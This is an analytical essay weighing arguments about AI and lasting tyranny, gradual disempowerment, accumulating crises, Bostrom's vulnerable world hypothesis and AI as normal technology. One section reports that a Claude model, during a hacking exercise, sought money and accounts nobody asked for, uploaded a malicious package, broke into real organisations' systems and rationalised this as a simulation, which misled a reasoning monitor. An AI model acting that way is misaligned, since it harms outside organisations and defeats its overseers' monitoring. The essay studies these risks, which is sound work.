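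Farrell and colleagues expect AI to leave autocrats worse informed, although it seems to offer them a way to learn what their subjects think without allowing a free press. A system trained on past arrests will flag the groups that the police already distrusted, and nobody will dare to point out the mistake. Software that deletes online complaints also deletes the government's best evidence that a policy is failing. The researchers think autocracies that rely on such systems could enter a "spiral of delusion".

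Officials distort the data as well. In 2022 local officials in Henan province reportedly switched people's covid health codes to red to stop them from travelling to protest about frozen bank deposits. Anyone who later used those codes to study the epidemic would have counted these depositors as a health risk. Anastasopoulos and Lian add that officials hide incidents when their superiors want calm and exaggerate them when superiors want vigilance, while ordinary people pretend to be loyal. A more powerful model trained on such records would learn the same falsehoods.

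Rulers also choose poor advisers. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, an economic model of dictatorship, describes a vicious circle in which repression makes a ruler safer for the moment but gives him more to lose if he falls. He therefore picks subordinates for loyalty at the expense of competence, gets worse advice and makes worse decisions.

A loyal and competent AI adviser could break this circle. It would have no career or family to protect, and it could check officials' reports against satellite images or electricity use, which are harder to fake. Amodei imagines a "virtual Bismarck" that plans a state's strategy. Such an adviser would not help a ruler who dislikes bad news, since he could have it retrained until it agreed with him.

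The ruler's information problem is good evidence that an AI tyranny would govern badly, but much weaker evidence that it would fall, because regimes can survive bad decisions. Mao's Great Leap Forward caused a famine that killed tens of millions of people, and his party still governs China.

### Foreign rivals

Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years because other countries defeated it. Rivals can also weaken a regime just by being better places to live. Caplan argues that members of the Soviet Communist Party lost faith in their system partly because people in the West were obviously richer and happier.

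Amodei thinks a country with a large enough lead in AI could overpower all the others. Nuclear weapons might not deter it, because its AI might locate hidden submarines or disable the satellites that warn of an attack. He does not claim to know that this would work, but he thinks the stakes are too high to rely on deterrence. The argument depends on AI far more capable than today's and a lead that keeps growing as each generation of AI helps build the next. If other countries stay close behind, the leader may never be able to overpower them.

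Even then, Amodei fears that several AI-armed dictatorships could divide up the world, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, each too strong for its own people to overthrow. That is possible, but foreign enemies make a regime less secure, because they shelter exiles, arm rebels and steal secrets. A government that banned new ideas to protect its founder's goals would also fall behind any rival that allowed them. For this reason, *AGI and Lock-in* makes its strongest claims only about an institution with uncontested military and economic power, which might arise if most major powers agreed to create it.

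Caplan considers a world government of this kind the greatest danger, and warns that people who want a world government to deal with other global catastrophes may be making totalitarianism more likely. Amodei wants democracies to keep advanced chips from their adversaries and form a coalition strong enough to contain autocracies, which he hopes the whole world will eventually join. He stresses that every member would remain sovereign. But the more countries join, the fewer will be left outside to resist if the coalition's strongest member stops being a democracy.

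## The case that civilisation could be lost without a surveillance state

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control of their societies without a dictator or anyone else setting out to take it from them. Loss of privacy plays only a small part in the argument.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people as well as they do partly because of deliberate efforts such as voting, striking and boycotting, but more because these systems need people in order to run. A government that lets its population starve soon has no taxpayers or soldiers. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. AI that did people's work better and more cheaply could end it.

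### The economy

For over a century, pay for work has made up about 60 per cent of United States GDP, the value of everything the country produces. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. The two overlap because people spend their pay. So people do most of the producing, mostly for other people. A customer can buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want her money, which she has mainly because somebody wants her work.

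Suppose one company lets AI choose its suppliers and investments, and does better than rivals who wait for their managers to decide. The rivals have to follow or lose business. Students and employers then stop investing in skills they expect machines to take over, which makes the machines more necessary. Earlier inventions also destroyed jobs, but each did a narrow task, such as weaving, and workers moved on to something else. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could do the new jobs too. In a simple model they present, wages rise while people still do the remaining tasks, then collapse before machines can do everything.

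People could lose influence without becoming poorer. In an invented example, an economy produces 100 units a year, of which workers earn 60. If AI makes the economy ten times larger while the workers' share falls to 10 per cent, they earn 100, which is more than before, but most of the income now goes to somebody or something else. The paper calls this "relative disempowerment". If their share falls to 3 per cent, they earn 30, half what they started with. "Absolute disempowerment" comes when people struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

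### Culture and the state

Ideas and customs have always needed people to spread them. An ideology that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them, which roughly limited how harmful a culture could become. AI systems that write, recommend and converse could keep such an ideology going without human believers.

Kulveit and colleagues' early example of a cultural pattern that suits machines is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Other companies' models could then adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. The example is rather weak, because people did most of the spreading, and Kulveit and colleagues accept that the harm was small.

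Governments need people for taxes, armies and administration. The paper compares a future AI-funded government to a "rentier state", one that lives on income such as oil revenue. Such a state needs less from its citizens and can buy the loyalty of its elites and army, so it has less reason to give everyone else a say. In South Korea and Taiwan, by contrast, rulers who needed an educated workforce helped create the conditions for democracy. If most tax came from AI companies' profits, governments would have less reason to educate people or listen to them. AI could also replace the soldiers and officials whose refusal to obey has ended some tyrannies, and draft laws so complicated that citizens would need AI to understand them.

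Norway is a counterexample, since it has large oil revenues and remains democratic. But it was a democracy before it found oil, and it still taxes its workers heavily. Its experience suggests that strong institutions can survive a new source of government income, at least while the government also needs taxes.

These changes could reinforce one another. Tobacco companies used their profits for decades to influence politicians and public opinion, and AI companies could do the same to get looser rules. Looser rules would let them replace more workers, which would increase their profits and leave governments more dependent on those profits.

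Some remedies could also leave people with less power. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, it would prevent poverty, but citizens would rely on the government for money while it no longer relied on them for taxes. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the whole process, though they suggest taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, and building AI delegates to argue for people's interests.

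### Would people let it happen?

One objection is that people own the companies and elect the governments, so they can intervene. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that scenarios like this one include only the feedback that makes things worse, when people also interpret what is happening to them and organise against it. English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 Hollywood's writers went on strike partly over AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers whom AI threatens are highly skilled, and may be better at organising than the textile workers were. He also doubts that disempowerment would be global, because the institutions of Europe, China and the United States are so different.

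This is a good reason to doubt that people would accept irrelevance without resisting, but a weaker reason to think they would win. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived. He also expects serious conflict over AI, in which people whose livelihoods depend on it defend it against those it has displaced. A strike works only while the employer needs the strikers, so resistance is most likely to succeed early. A country that holds back on AI may also fall behind others that don't.

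Owners may not be safe either. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. Those entrepreneurs were people, though, so the example doesn't show whether owners would lose control to their own machines.

Some people may not want to resist. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, November 2026) reported a debate over whether people should willingly step aside for superintelligent AI. According to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), the report attributed some sympathy for this idea to people inside Anthropic. Amodei, the company's chief executive, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will, and said AI should stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes". Meta's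 Alexandr Wang and OpenAI's Sam Altman also warned against giving up control.

Amodei distinguished between letting AI govern and letting it do particular jobs. Mills's follow-up, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026), gives Amodei's examples of such jobs: driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software from start to finish. Amodei thinks more autonomy in these jobs would often be desirable and save many lives. He also said it may make sense to slow or stop some uses of AI.

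Gradual disempowerment challenges that distinction. In this scenario, people hand over one useful task after another, without ever voting to let AI govern, until the politicians who formally make decisions rely on AI to work out what the law is, what it should be and how to write it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of Anthropic's codebase in September. This shows how quickly people will delegate skilled work when a machine is good at it, but not that Anthropic's staff have lost control of the company, since they can still decide what software they want.

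### Harms that accumulate

Societies might also break down before AI had replaced most people. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts "decisive" risks, in which one abrupt event ruins humanity, with "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller disruptions weaken a society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares the accumulative kind to climate change, where each emission does very little by itself.

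Kasirzadeh's main illustration is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake videos have made the news hard to trust, and homes are full of badly secured devices. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash financial markets that automated trading had already made unstable, and people riot. Years of disinformation divide them further and make order harder to restore. Governments are too busy at home to work together, and regional conflicts grow into wars. Kasirzadeh includes mass surveillance among the background problems, but the sequence from blackout to war does not depend on it.

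Societies have recovered from blackouts, crashes and riots, so the argument depends on each harm making the next harder to deal with. Bales suggests four ways this could happen. Inequality creates ambitious people with no route into the elite, who may try to overthrow it with the support of the poor. Repeated emergencies use up the people and money needed for the next, as covid did in British hospitals. Rich people with private doctors and gated communities have less reason to fix what is going wrong. And disinformation stops people from agreeing on what the problem is.

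How bad this gets depends on how much further harm each harm causes. Suppose, again with invented figures, that AI does 100 units of direct harm and each round of harm causes another half as large. The total is 200. If each round is instead nine-tenths as large as the last, the total is 1,000, and if the rounds do not shrink, it grows without limit. Moderately stronger feedback can therefore turn a bad decade into a collapse.

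The feedback could also reduce harm. Bales concedes that a dramatic AI accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents other harms, and that AI might make governments more capable or help defend against cyberattacks more than it helps attackers. He mostly sets these possibilities aside because he wants to understand the cases that go badly. That is a reasonable way to look for dangers, but it leaves open whether the interactions will do more harm than good overall.

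Historians may object that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity recovered. Kasirzadeh replies that today's societies are far more interconnected, and points to how fast covid disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide. But most of those supply chains recovered within a few years, and the connections that spread a shock also let countries send each other vaccines or spare parts.

Another worry is that "interaction" is too vague to test, since almost any run of bad news could seem to confirm it. Kasirzadeh answers that complexity is a reason to build better monitoring and computer simulations, which is sensible but does not yet provide a test. Gradual disempowerment is easier to test. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) draws it as a flowchart, from more capable AI to widespread use, lost jobs and people who cannot afford to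 live, and researchers can look for each step. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes. If AI came to do most work while people's pay stayed near 60 per cent of GDP, the economic part of their argument would be wrong. Researchers could test the polycrisis in a similar way by checking whether places that had suffered one AI harm coped worse with the next than similar places that had not.

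### Institutions that stop adapting

In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2025) argue that AI damages the features that let courts, universities and newspapers adapt. They call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions". People who expect society to cope with advanced AI usually count on these institutions to adapt.

Hartzog and Silbey think institutions adapt because experienced people argue with one another within a framework of rules. They say AI interferes with this process. Staff who hand difficult work to a machine lose the skill to do it and to notice when the machine is wrong. Automated decisions remove chances for people to object. People who consult software instead of colleagues lose the relationships that make honest disagreement possible. They think these effects follow from using AI as its designers intended, so keeping it away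 from malicious people would not prevent them.

In an invented example, an experienced official at a benefits office notices that a rule keeps cutting off people who have just left hospital. She complains to her manager, and the rule changes. If software applies the rule instead, each claimant may get a faster answer, but nobody sees enough cases to notice the pattern.

The danger is real, but "death sentence" goes too far. The same office could use software to search its decisions for this sort of pattern, and officials could then discuss the results. Whether staff lose their skills depends on which tasks they give away and whether they keep practising. Hartzog and Silbey warn about where AI leads if no rules restrain it, so they leave some room for institutions to save themselves.

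### Losing control of the machines

Everything so far could happen with AI systems that do what they are told, but the best-known fear about AI is that they won't. People who share this fear argue that a machine's intelligence does not determine its goals, so a very capable system could have almost any goal. They add that a system can achieve most goals more easily if it has more resources and isn't switched off, an idea known as instrumental convergence. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example, a superintelligent system whose only goal is to make paperclips wipes out humanity, because people might turn it off and their bodies contain material it could use.

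In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The models were playing "capture the flag", an exercise in which a hacker must find a hidden piece of information on a target machine. They had been told that they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected.

The incident that worried Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5. The model needed an email account, and signing up required a phone number, so it searched for cryptocurrency to buy one. It found none, but it found a free email service. It then opened an account on PyPI, a public site from which programmers install software, and uploaded a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed the package. One of them leaked login details, which the model used to get into a security company's database.

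Throughout the incident, Mythos 5 wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic largely accepted this explanation in July, but now thinks the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. When researchers re-ran parts of the incident with stronger signs that the internet was real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the task, it was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models.

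The search for money and an email account is a small example of instrumental convergence, since nobody had asked for either. The incidents also show that a capable model can justify crossing a limit to itself and can mislead software that monitors it. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads models' reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

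But the models were trying to finish their assigned exercises, and Anthropic found no sign that they had other goals, tried to hide evidence or coordinated with each other. The testers had switched off the usual safeguards and asked them to hack something. Another model stopped when it identified its target as real, although it kept going in most re-runs. So this is good evidence of recklessness but poor evidence that AI systems seek power. Anthropic was also judging its own products, though it has agreed to let METR, an independent evaluator, investigate.

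Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. The model again took unauthorised actions, so the faulty connection does not explain all of them.

For incidents like these to escalate to the loss of civilisation, AI systems would have to be much more capable, pursue power over long periods, and be impossible for people to stop even with the help of other AI. Bales thinks it is reasonable to doubt each of these conditions, but he also thinks a takeover would be easier in a society that had already been through the other troubles. AI systems that already ran most companies and armies would have little left to seize, and a government exhausted by other crises might not notice in time. He compares this to the Spanish conquests in the Americas, which some historians think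 went faster where power was concentrated, because a single strike could capture most of it.

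## The case that a dangerous world needs more surveillance

The fear of tyranny is a reason to limit what governments can see. But a lone person with a terrible enough weapon could also ruin a civilisation, and privacy would help that person prepare. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom concludes that if an invention put such a weapon within almost anyone's reach, the world might have to watch everybody.

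### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom puts down to luck.

Bostrom's main example is an alternative history in which a nuclear bomb needs only a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and a real bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine countries have nuclear weapons.

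Szilard could not have kept this secret for long. To persuade other physicists not to publish, he would have had to tell them why, and somebody else would have had the same idea anyway. If the government had banned nuclear physics, the physicists who lost their jobs would have speculated about the reason. After a few cities were destroyed, governments might have banned glass and seized batteries, but some people would have hidden theirs. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic scenario, people abandon the cities, and the police raid homes and execute anyone who has the banned materials. In the pessimistic scenario, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

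The vulnerable world hypothesis is, roughly, that the urn contains at least one black ball. In Bostrom's more exact version, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation "extremely likely" unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three parts:

- Governments cannot watch people closely enough, or step in fast enough, to make serious crimes by individuals and small groups virtually impossible.
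- No reliable mechanism makes countries cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and governments have a wide range of motives, and a few of them, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, now about 1.2 billion people, or the loss of more than half of world GDP for over a decade. Not every disaster of that size would cause civilisational harm. The Black Death killed a larger share of Europeans, and Europe recovered. Bostrom chose a threshold below civilisational harm because he thinks even people who distrust surveillance would accept much more of it to prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions.

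The EA Forum's *Vulnerable world hypothesis* identifies an early version of the hypothesis in Bertrand Russell's 1945 speech to the House of Lords. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

### When surveillance would help

Bostrom describes four ways in which a technology could make the world vulnerable, and watching individuals is central to only one of them.

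| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | Would watching individuals help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups | Bombs made of glass, metal and a battery | Yes |
| 2a | Powerful states gain a strong incentive to cause mass destruction | A nuclear first strike that the enemy cannot answer | Probably not, and it could make war likelier |
| 2b | Huge numbers of people each gain by doing slight damage | Much worse global warming | Rarely, since governments can punish polluters afterwards |
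| 0 | A technology that seemed worth using has a hidden danger | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Very little, since nobody intends harm |

A Type 1 weapon does not have to be both extremely easy to make and extremely destructive. Bostrom imagines teams of five semi-skilled people who each work for a year. Most cities would probably survive if each team could make one small nuclear bomb, but civilisation would probably last only a few years if each could make a germ that kills billions after a single release. AI could bring that situation closer by supplying skills that the teams lack.

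Bostrom finds that no gentler remedy works in every case. Stopping all invention would itself be a catastrophe. Threats of punishment don't deter people who are willing to die. Even halving the apocalyptic residual might cut the Type 1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows whether devastation would take one willing attacker or ten thousand. Reducing the number of potential attackers from 2,000 to 1,000 would prevent devastation only if the number required is somewhere in between.

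The remaining option is for every country to have policing that stops attacks before they happen. Bostrom writes that if one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a state that refused to monitor its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protected their privacy, would be a "delinquent member of the international community". He compares it to a failed state that shelters pirates. People worried about permanent tyranny would see that constitution as one of the main things keeping people safe.

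### The freedom tag

Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" as an example of very intensive surveillance, naming it after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard could see every cell. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck that has cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI interprets the video and sound in real time, including the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, the software sends the feed to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. People may remove the tag only where other sensors can watch them, which includes most indoor spaces. The cameras could also read encrypted messages off the wearer's screen.

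As safeguards, the system blurs intimate body parts, can hide faces until investigators need them, and uses both software and people to check for abuse by the officers.

Bostrom offers the tag as a thought experiment and gives no verdict on whether anyone should build it. He chose its Orwellian name as a reminder of how people could use such a system. He warns that it could protect despots from rebellion and leave people with unpopular beliefs nowhere to hide. People who think everything they say is on the record, he adds, may become "guarded and blandly conventional". He also warns that a world government would create a "single point of failure", since one bad ideology or interest group could capture it and forbid any alternative.

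The paper says that if the tag cost about $140 per person per year, monitoring the entire world would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP. It does not break down the $140 or predict when the price might fall that far. With about 7.7 billion people in 2019, the total would be $1.08 trillion a year. The claim holds if that year's GDP is adjusted for price differences between countries, which puts the total at about 0.8 per cent, but not at market exchange rates, which put it at about 1.2 per cent.

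AI mainly changes the cost of reviewing the footage. At an illustrative $10 an hour, the whole $140 would pay for 14 hours of an officer's time per wearer, out of 8,760 hours in a year. Even if everything else were free, software would have to clear more than 99.8 per cent of the footage without human help. Better AI could also reduce false alarms, and so the number of police visits. It would have much less effect on the cost of the tags, networks and storage, or of the police who respond to real threats.

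Money is probably not the main obstacle. Jones notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that American policymakers value a life at around $10 million. By that standard, $140 a year would be worth paying if it cut an American's yearly risk of death by about 1 in 70,000. Bostrom thinks the tag might even save money by preventing ordinary crime, though neither calculation counts the loss of freedom.

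### Building it in advance

Bostrom doubts that a government would have time to start watching everyone after it saw a black ball. A laboratory might publish a result, and a week later a blogger might explain how anyone could use it to kill millions. A surveillance system would take years to build. He therefore considers building one early and leaving most of it switched off.

He admits that this creates a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", in which the next ruler only has to switch the system on. Two of his replies are that designers could require several independent bodies to approve each use, and that a system built calmly might be safer than one a frightened government hastily builds after an attack. The second reply is weaker if such an attack is unlikely, because if none comes, building the system will have created an unnecessary danger.

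### Does such a weapon exist, and who would use it?

Very few people want to kill everyone, and most terrorists have political goals that mass death would not serve. Bostrom argues that a tiny fraction would be enough. If one person in a million belonged to the apocalyptic residual, that would be about 8,000 people. Both al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to get nuclear and biological weapons. Aum's biological attacks failed even though it had money and trained scientists, and its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 14 people. Its history shows that the motive exists, and that the difficulty of making and using such weapons has done much to protect everyone else.

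The economist Robin Hanson, in a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), doubts that this protection is weakening. He had seen no data showing that small groups can do more damage than they used to, whether with guns, germs or computers. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone could 2,000 years ago. The claim has some basis, since a lone arsonist could burn down much of a wooden city. Hanson also argues that unlikely disasters can justify less government as well as more.

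His post predates today's AI models, so it cannot show whether they have changed the trend. A flat trend is also poor evidence against a sudden jump. Michael Nielsen, in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, said as an expert in explosives that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains with a thin protective coating. Its inhabitants have never seen a fire, because carbon dioxide puts out most fires. Then their chemists learn to light the sand, which burns in carbon dioxide, and the fire spreads across the planet. Nielsen has not done the detailed chemistry, but the example shows how a civilisation could be vulnerable for thousands of years without suspecting it.

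He contrasts Bostrom's hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", the idea that such inventions are extremely unlikely. He thinks nobody can test either hypothesis in the usual way, because both concern all possible future technologies. People can therefore disagree about the probability by a factor of a hundred, and a government could use Bostrom's hypothesis to justify almost any amount of surveillance unless it had to name the weapon it was worried about.

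### Narrower protections

When people can identify a danger, they can often monitor a few things closely instead of everyone. In 2019 Bostrom suggested that a few monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need a machine to make it. He also proposed background checks for staff in some laboratories, better monitoring of disease outbreaks, and better air filters. These measures would leave nearly everyone's privacy intact.

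The damage a technology can do also depends on its surroundings. Fire, in Nielsen's example, is much less dangerous where there are fire-resistant materials and fire brigades. Cheap vaccines and good masks could likewise make an engineered germ less dangerous. If they reduced the danger enough that devastation was no longer extremely likely, the germ would no longer be a black ball. Bostrom's case for mass surveillance therefore applies to weapons that every other defence has failed to stop. He thinks targeted measures are a sensible place to start but cover only some scenarios and may work only for a while.

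Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, suggests that researchers map how technologies depend on one another, so that they can find the branches that lead to dangerous ones and avoid them. This could help with dangers that scientists already partly understand. But the map would also be useful to anyone looking for a weapon, and Bostrom notes that risk assessment can itself spread dangerous information.

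### The watchers as a danger

Ćirković also argues that surveillance could create the people it is meant to catch. A fictional example is Ye Wenjie, an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of the apocalyptic residual. More policing could therefore produce more attackers, who would then seem to justify still more policing.

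The mechanism is plausible, but a novel is weak evidence for it. Bostrom's reasoning about halving the residual also applies in reverse, so doubling it might raise the Type 1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. A very effective system could still prevent more deaths than this effect would cause.

The more serious danger is that the people in charge would use the system for their own ends. A world government able to stop every terrorist plot could use the same cameras to stop every opposition meeting. Because it would have few foreign rivals, its rule could well become locked in. It might also keep the weapons it denied to everyone else.

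Nielsen wonders whether "provably beneficial surveillance" could avoid this. He means a system with very strong guarantees that it would detect catastrophic threats and leave people at least as free as they are now. It might use methods that search data without exposing it. He is encouraged by how little harm Apple, Google, Microsoft and the NSA seem to have done, given how much they know. But Apple, unlike the operators of the freedom tag, cannot arrest anyone, and Nielsen does not yet have a design.

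### What a defender has to show

Advocates of universal surveillance for safety must show that it would work well enough against the weapon in question. Suppose 1,000 people try to release a germ that would kill billions, and the system has a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping each of them, independently of the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is still 63 per cent. If the system has a 99.99 per cent chance of stopping each person, that falls to about 10 per cent. Even this protection could be lost if one country stayed outside the system.

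The defender must also count only the benefit that narrower measures would not provide. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the chance of a Type 1 catastrophe this century is 10 per cent and targeted controls would halve it to 5 per cent. If universal surveillance then prevented four-fifths of the remaining risk, it would lower the chance by a further 4 percentage points. If lasting tyranny would be as bad as the catastrophe, the system makes the world safer only if it raises the chance of tyranny by less than 4 points.

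That standard is hard to meet for a system that might have to run for generations. If the system added a 0.1 per cent chance each year that somebody would use it to set up a lasting tyranny, the chance over a century would be nearly 10 per cent. A defender could argue for a lower figure by showing that the danger was temporary, and that the people running the system could not stop others from switching it off once the danger had passed.

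## The case that AI will spread slowly enough for society to adapt

Most of the harm that people fear from AI would come from organisations using it, and organisations usually take years to change how they work. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, bases its general view of AI on this slow pace of change. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. If AI spreads at that pace, people will have time to see what goes wrong and respond with laws, safety standards and new habits.

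Some readers have misunderstood the word "normal". In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor explain that they expect AI to have profound and often surprising effects, and they don't predict that it will stop improving. They argue that benefits and harms arrive when people use AI, often long after a laboratory has built it, which gives society many chances to intervene. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* objects that "normal" is the wrong word if machines that can do much of people's work arrive within a few decades. That objection may be right, but the argument that AI will spread slowly doesn't depend on the label.

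### From the laboratory to ordinary life

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the process into stages, each with its own speed limit. The examples in this table come from Narayanan's talk, also called *AI as Normal Technology*.

| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Invention of new methods | Large language models | Computing costs, and researchers crowding around popular ideas |
| Innovation, or making products | An AI code editor | Making a capable model reliable |
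| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Learning what the product is good for |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Reorganising firms and changing rules |

A method that works well in one setting can take decades to become a product in another. The game-playing program AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars also learn from experience, but they took over two decades to become a product because each round of learning had to be safe on real roads. AI may also spread slowly in offices, because much of what a system would need to know is not written down.

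Once a product exists, people have to find out where it helps. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey from August 2024 in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours. In their later guide, they write that "deployment is not diffusion", because a company can release a model to hundreds of millions of people overnight but cannot make them use it well. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of its users used one on any given day.

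Adaptation is the least predictable stage because it often needs many parties to agree. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the costs of not replacing it are enormous. With the personalisation in the table, developers would sit down with a client and generate software on the spot for one team, or even one person. In an interview published by O'Reilly, Narayanan said this would take decades and that the timing had little to do with how fast AI improves.

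### What happened with electricity

Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but for nearly 40 years electric generators did little for productivity. The economic historian Paul David traced the delay to factories laid out around steam engines, which drove every machine through shafts and belts. Owners who only replaced the engine with an electric motor saved little. The large gains came after owners rearranged their buildings around the production line. They also had to give workers more freedom and change how they hired and trained them, and owners in each industry learned what worked by experimenting.

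AI reaches people through devices they already own, so it does not need new wiring or buildings. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this has probably made AI spread slightly faster. They think it mainly makes the spread feel faster, because people must decide whether to use each new feature as soon as they hear of it, whereas they adopted the internet gradually as prices fell.

A bigger difference is that AI can help organisations adapt to it, whereas a generator could not help redesign the factory. AI can write training material, convert old records and suggest how to reorganise a department. The blogger theahura (2026) argues in *AI is not a normal technology* that the whole dispute depends on whether AI can eventually do everything people can, including managing other AI. This leaves out laws, unions and customers, which can delay a change however capable the AI is. But if AI can do much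 of the work of adapting, 40 years is probably too long an estimate.

### Why high-stakes uses come last

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes do the most damage. In earlier work they listed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, to make decisions about them. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods, and none used transformers, the design behind today's language models.

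A sepsis warning tool from the health software company Epic illustrates the reason. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed to predict it well in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting diagnoses that had already been made.

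The example also counts against them, because hospitals were already using the tool when its faults came to light. American regulators have also approved more than 1,200 medical AI applications, up from roughly 40 a decade earlier, according to City Journal. But most of these help doctors read scans, which leaves a doctor in charge. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly note that although most American doctors in one survey said they used AI, much of that use was for chores such as transcribing notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 to 12 per cent between 2023 and 2024.

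They apply the same reasoning to machines that escape control. A robot that would steal paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly would fail in a shop long before anyone let it run a factory. The break-ins by Anthropic's models partly support this, since security tests revealed them. But the tests themselves harmed outside organisations, so trying a system in a less important setting does not always contain the damage.

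### Resilience instead of drastic control

Bostrom's answer to a dangerous enough technology was to watch everybody. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer *resilience*, which means preparing society to limit the damage from shocks it cannot foresee. They would protect the free press, require companies to report accidents, shield whistleblowers and help defenders adopt AI. They reject *nonproliferation*, which means keeping powerful AI in a few hands by requiring licences and banning models that anyone can download.

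Their example is phishing, in which a fraudster sends emails that trick people into giving away passwords. A model often cannot distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from a fraudster's. Making the model refuse such requests would block honest users, and a determined fraudster could get round the refusal. Email filters and secure browsers work better, whoever wrote the message. Their similar proposal for biological weapons is to restrict dangerous materials and equipment and screen purchases, much as Bostrom suggested for DNA.

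They also argue that nonproliferation would be hard to enforce. Many organisations already know how to build capable models, and the cost keeps falling, so governments would need ever harsher measures to stop them from doing so. If nonproliferation left only a few models, a single flaw could affect everyone who used them, much as computer worms spread widely when most office machines ran Windows. A review on Jotwell, where legal scholars discuss one another's work, draws the practical lesson that laws against the catastrophic harms of AGI would be premature.

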